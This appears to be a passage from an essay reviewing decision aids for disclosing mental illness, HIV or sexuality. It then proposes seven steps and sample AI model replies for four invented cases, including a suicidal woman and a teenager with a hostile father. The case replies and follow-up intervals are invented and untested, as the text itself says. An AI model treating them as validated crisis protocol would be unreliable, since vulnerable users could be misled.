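CORAL ("Conceal or Reveal") is a 12-page booklet for people deciding whether to tell an employer about a mental illness. Telling can lead to discrimination, but a British employer who has no way of knowing about a disability has no duty to make adjustments for it. The booklet covers the pros and cons of disclosure, the reader's needs and values, and when and whom to tell, and ends with a section for recording a decision. Most people finish it in about half an hour. The team wrote in its protocol, *A decision aid to assist decisions on disclosure of mental health status* (2012), that it hadn't designed the booklet to raise or lower the rate of disclosure.

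*Decision aid on disclosure of mental health status to an employer* (Henderson, Brohan and colleagues, 2013) tested a booklet with 80 people from job-support services in London, all at least moderately torn about telling. Half received the booklet as well as the usual help. After three months, decisional conflict, meaning uncertainty and dissatisfaction about a choice, had fallen by 22.7 points out of 100 in the booklet group and by 11.2 in the other. Seven people in the booklet group had full-time jobs, compared with one in the other group, but these numbers are too small to draw firm conclusions from. People who had used the booklet were not detectably closer to a final decision, and the only difficulty they reported was writing their decision down. One team of job advisers felt that the booklet was incompatible with its "pro-disclosure" philosophy.

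*Effectiveness of a Stigma Awareness Intervention on Reemployment* (Janssens, Joosen and colleagues, 2023) tested a Dutch version of the booklet with 153 unemployed people. After six months, 51% of those who received it had found work, compared with 26% of the control group. The first group's job advisers had also attended training on stigma, so the booklet may not have caused the difference. Decisional conflict did not differ between the groups, perhaps because the Dutch study, unlike the London one, did not select people who were torn about telling.

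### Versions on a screen

Some disclosure aids are already digital. Zurashvili, Pashalishvili and colleagues (2026), in *Using nominal group technique to select an HIV status disclosure decision aid*, describe nine aids for people with stigmatized conditions. The nine include READY, seven short online modules for employees, and an 84-page digital guide adapted from HOP, but none is a chatbot. HOP itself also has an online version, which Rüsch and colleagues believe nobody has evaluated.

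When Zurashvili and colleagues asked people in the country of Georgia to rank the formats, HIV care providers preferred digital aids, while people with HIV preferred sessions with a person, partly because of trust. The participants with HIV had agreed to attend a meeting about it, though, so people who hide it more carefully might prefer digital aids.

Tough Talks, an American app, comes closer to what an assistant could do. Its users talk to AI-driven animated characters to practise telling partners, friends and relatives that they have HIV. In *Tough Talks virtual simulation HIV disclosure intervention for young men*, Stamp, Muessig and colleagues (2024) describe a trial with 156 young men. Enrolment ended in April 2022, before ChatGPT came out, so the trial can't show how well a current assistant would play a frightened mother or an angry boyfriend.

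### Steps an assistant could follow

An assistant could adapt these methods into seven steps.

1. Ask what the user fears. Someone may dread contempt, a stay in hospital or hurting the listener, and each calls for a different reply. IWH, a Canadian research institute, reports in *A new tool to help workers make health disclosure decision* that over a third of the people in one study had significant health needs and support available at work, yet were very reluctant or unsure about telling. Pointing out the support would not have dealt with what was holding them back.
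2. Ask who already knows, and how much. If a man's brother knows about his drinking, he can ask his brother for help without telling anyone new.
3. Compare possible listeners. The user can consider how each one talks about people with the same trouble, whom they might tell and what they could take away. Hörger, Fleck and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure of mental illness in everyday life*, interviewed 18 young people who had taken part in HOP. One had lost a friend because some parents heard about her illness from their children, and the friend's mother forbade the girls to meet.
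4. Consider telling part of it, or telling someone anonymously. One boy in the same study doesn't tell people everything, partly so that nobody can argue that his reasons for attempting suicide weren't good enough.
5. Rehearse the words. A short opening sentence is easier to say when nervous. It helps to add what the listener should do, such as just listen.
6. Plan for a bad reaction. The young people found it useful to act out such reactions, and one learned to tell herself, "Those are their reactions, not mine." Someone who depends on the listener also needs to know where they could sleep that night.
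7. Leave the choice open. The user can tell someone, keep quiet or wait, and doesn't have to decide today.

No study has tested this sequence, and the trials of HOP and CORAL don't show which parts help. The assistant should spread the steps over several messages, because seven questions at once would feel like an interrogation. It should also ask first whether the user wants to discuss telling anyone, and take the reasons for keeping quiet as seriously as the reasons for telling, because rehearsing a conversation can make telling seem already decided.

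The four cases below are invented, and so are the sample replies, which no study has tested.

### A gay teenager with hostile parents

A 14-year-old boy writes that he is gay and that his father has said he would throw out a gay son. He is tired of lying and wants to tell his parents and get it over with. An assistant could reply: "It sounds exhausting to watch what you say at home all the time. You don't have to tell your parents now, and what your dad said is a good reason to be careful. Do you feel safe at home? Does anyone else know?"

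Because he raised the subject himself, an assistant following the keep-the-confidence view would talk it through with him too. On the bridge view, it would also help him look for someone safer to tell first, perhaps an anonymous LGBTQ+ line, or a teacher once he has found out what the teacher would have to pass on. Someone who favours bringing in another person has no reason to do so while he is safe. On all three views, the assistant should avoid pushing him to tell his parents.

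HOP's television test could backfire here, because a suspicious father may wonder why his son mentioned a gay character, while a colleague will probably forget the remark. The boy can learn a good deal by listening to what his parents say unprompted. This seems safer, though no study has compared the two approaches.

The assistant also shouldn't assume that all his troubles come from his sexuality. If he asks next week why he can't sleep, the cause may just be an exam. *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (2026) found that once users mentioned an LGBTQIA+ identity, models sometimes brought up themes like past rejection and emotional vulnerability unnecessarily.

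The reply would change most if the user had a plan to kill himself or if his father was hurting him. The assistant should then say that an adult outside the home needs to know today, and help him choose one. If he refused, only the view that the assistant should bring in another person would support alerting someone anyway.

### An adult with a suicide plan whose therapist doesn't know

A woman sees a therapist every week but hasn't told him that she has a plan to kill herself. An assistant could reply: "I'm glad you told me. Have you done anything to hurt yourself today? Do you think you might act on this plan tonight? I'll keep talking with you, but I can't come over or check that you're safe, so I think a person should know about this now."

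Here the assistant has to ask about danger before it asks what she is afraid of or whom she could tell. If she has already hurt herself, she needs emergency care. If she is safe for the next few hours, the assistant can ask what she thinks the therapist would do, and help her write to him today instead of waiting for the next session. She might write, "I've been hiding how bad things are. I have a plan to kill myself, and I'm scared of being sent to hospital." He may not see it in time, so she also needs someone she can reach tonight, such as a crisis line or a friend who can stay with her.

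On every view, the assistant should ask directly, keep talking, offer a crisis number and refuse to help her hide the plan from her therapist. On the keep-the-confidence view, it would then let her decide whether anyone else finds out. On the bridge view, it would keep helping her tonight with whatever stops her from telling someone. If she expected to act and refused to contact anyone, supporters of bringing in a person would want the company to alert her trusted contact or have a trained person step in, where the product allows it.

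What matters most is whether she might act on suicidal thoughts before she next speaks to someone who can help. If she has passing thoughts of suicide but no plan, she can go through the seven steps slowly. HOP provides little guidance if the danger is more immediate. The trial that Hörger and colleagues drew on excluded acutely suicidal people. A trial of a version for people who have survived a suicide attempt had only 38 participants, whose attempts could have been at any time in their lives. So there is no good evidence that weighing the pros and cons of telling is safe for someone who may kill herself that night.

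### A man hiding a relapse from his wife

A man has been drinking again for two weeks after eight months sober, and he wants to stop before his wife notices. An assistant would usually tell him to get professional help. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) found that models recommended consulting a professional in 82.2% of replies about alcohol use disorder. The man has stopped drinking before, so he may already know whom to call.

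An assistant could reply: "You've done this once, so let's look at what worked. How much are you drinking each day? If it's a lot, it's safer to talk to a doctor before you stop, because stopping suddenly can be dangerous. Who helped you last time, and do they know about this?"

A man who has been drinking again for two weeks may find it easier to first tell a former counsellor or a friend from a support group than his wife, who could feel betrayed. On the keep-the-confidence view, the assistant would help him stop drinking and discuss his wife only if he wanted to. On the bridge view, it would also ask whether he wants to think about how she might help if she knew. If he does, they could draft a sentence such as "I've been drinking again, I've called the clinic, and I wanted you to hear it from me." Two weeks of drinking doesn't in itself justify escalation. None of the views supports ordering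 him to confess or advising him to keep it from her.

They give less guidance if he asks the assistant to write a text message saying he is working late when he is in a bar. Declining to write the lie while still helping him stop seems best, but no study has tested whether that keeps someone like him talking or drives him away.

The reply would change if he were driving his children home after drinking. The assistant should then tell him plainly not to drive, help him arrange another lift, and argue for telling his wife or another adult who can take over. The children can't protect themselves, and nobody else knows about the danger.

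There is little research on HOP and alcohol. Rüsch and colleagues excluded people whose only diagnosis was an alcohol or drug disorder, partly because the stigma of these disorders differs from that of other mental illness. Disclosing Recovery, another of the aids that Zurashvili and colleagues describe, is a session of about an hour for people taking medication for opioid addiction. Participants write a script and plan when, how and whom to tell, and in a small trial this improved the quality of their decisions. But a recovery is probably easier to tell someone about than a relapse.

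### A woman whose partner monitors her phone

A woman writes that she wants to leave her partner but has told nobody, and that he goes through her phone. An assistant could reply: "Could he see this conversation? If so, it may be safer to stop here and continue on a device and account he can't get into. If you're in danger right now, call the emergency number if you can."

Working through the seven steps on this phone would be dangerous because it would leave him a record of whom she trusts and what she plans to say. Zurashvili and colleagues note that telling people that one has HIV can lead to violence from a partner, and this man might be violent if he learned that she was leaving. On all three views, the assistant should first check whether the device is safe and never urge her to confront him.

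Once she is somewhere safe, an assistant on the keep-the-confidence view would answer her questions about refuges, money or the law and leave the rest to her. On the bridge view, it would also help her choose someone she can talk to unobserved, perhaps a colleague whose phone she can borrow, and practise a call to a domestic abuse service. Supporters of bringing in a person would want help sent if he were attacking her. But if she is also suicidal and had earlier named him as her trusted contact, an automatic alert could go to the man she is afraid of. The assistant therefore has to consider whether he can read its reply and who would receive any alert.

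### After the user says no

HOP's fourth session, held three or four weeks after the third, is a rough precedent for an assistant returning to the subject once. The comparison is limited because people who join HOP have asked to discuss disclosure, whereas a user who has just said no has asked not to discuss it.

An assistant could respond to a no with: "All right, I won't keep raising it. Would you like me to ask again in a month or so, or would you rather bring it up yourself?" If the user prefers to bring it up, the assistant should wait. Otherwise it can ask once more and, after a second no, drop the subject unless the situation changes. In the four cases, that would mean:

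| User | When to ask again after a no |
|---|---|
| Gay teenager who is safe | Once, after about a month, if he agreed to it |
| Woman with a suicide plan | In the same conversation, and for as long as the danger lasts |
| Man who has relapsed | Once, after about a month if he agreed to it, or immediately if he puts someone else at risk |
| Woman with a monitored phone | Never on that phone unless she raises it and says it is safe |

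No study has tested these intervals. When the assistant asks the suicidal woman again, it can change the question. If she won't tell her therapist because she fears being hospitalized, the assistant can discuss that fear or ask about a friend who could stay with her tonight. Asking again is riskier for the woman whose phone is monitored, because her partner might see a friendly reminder sent a month later.

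An assistant without memory may ask again in every new chat, so it has good reason to raise the subject only when it bears on what the user wants help with. Circumstances can also improve. If the teenager writes a year later that he has moved in with an aunt who knows he is gay, the assistant can ask whether that changes anything for him.
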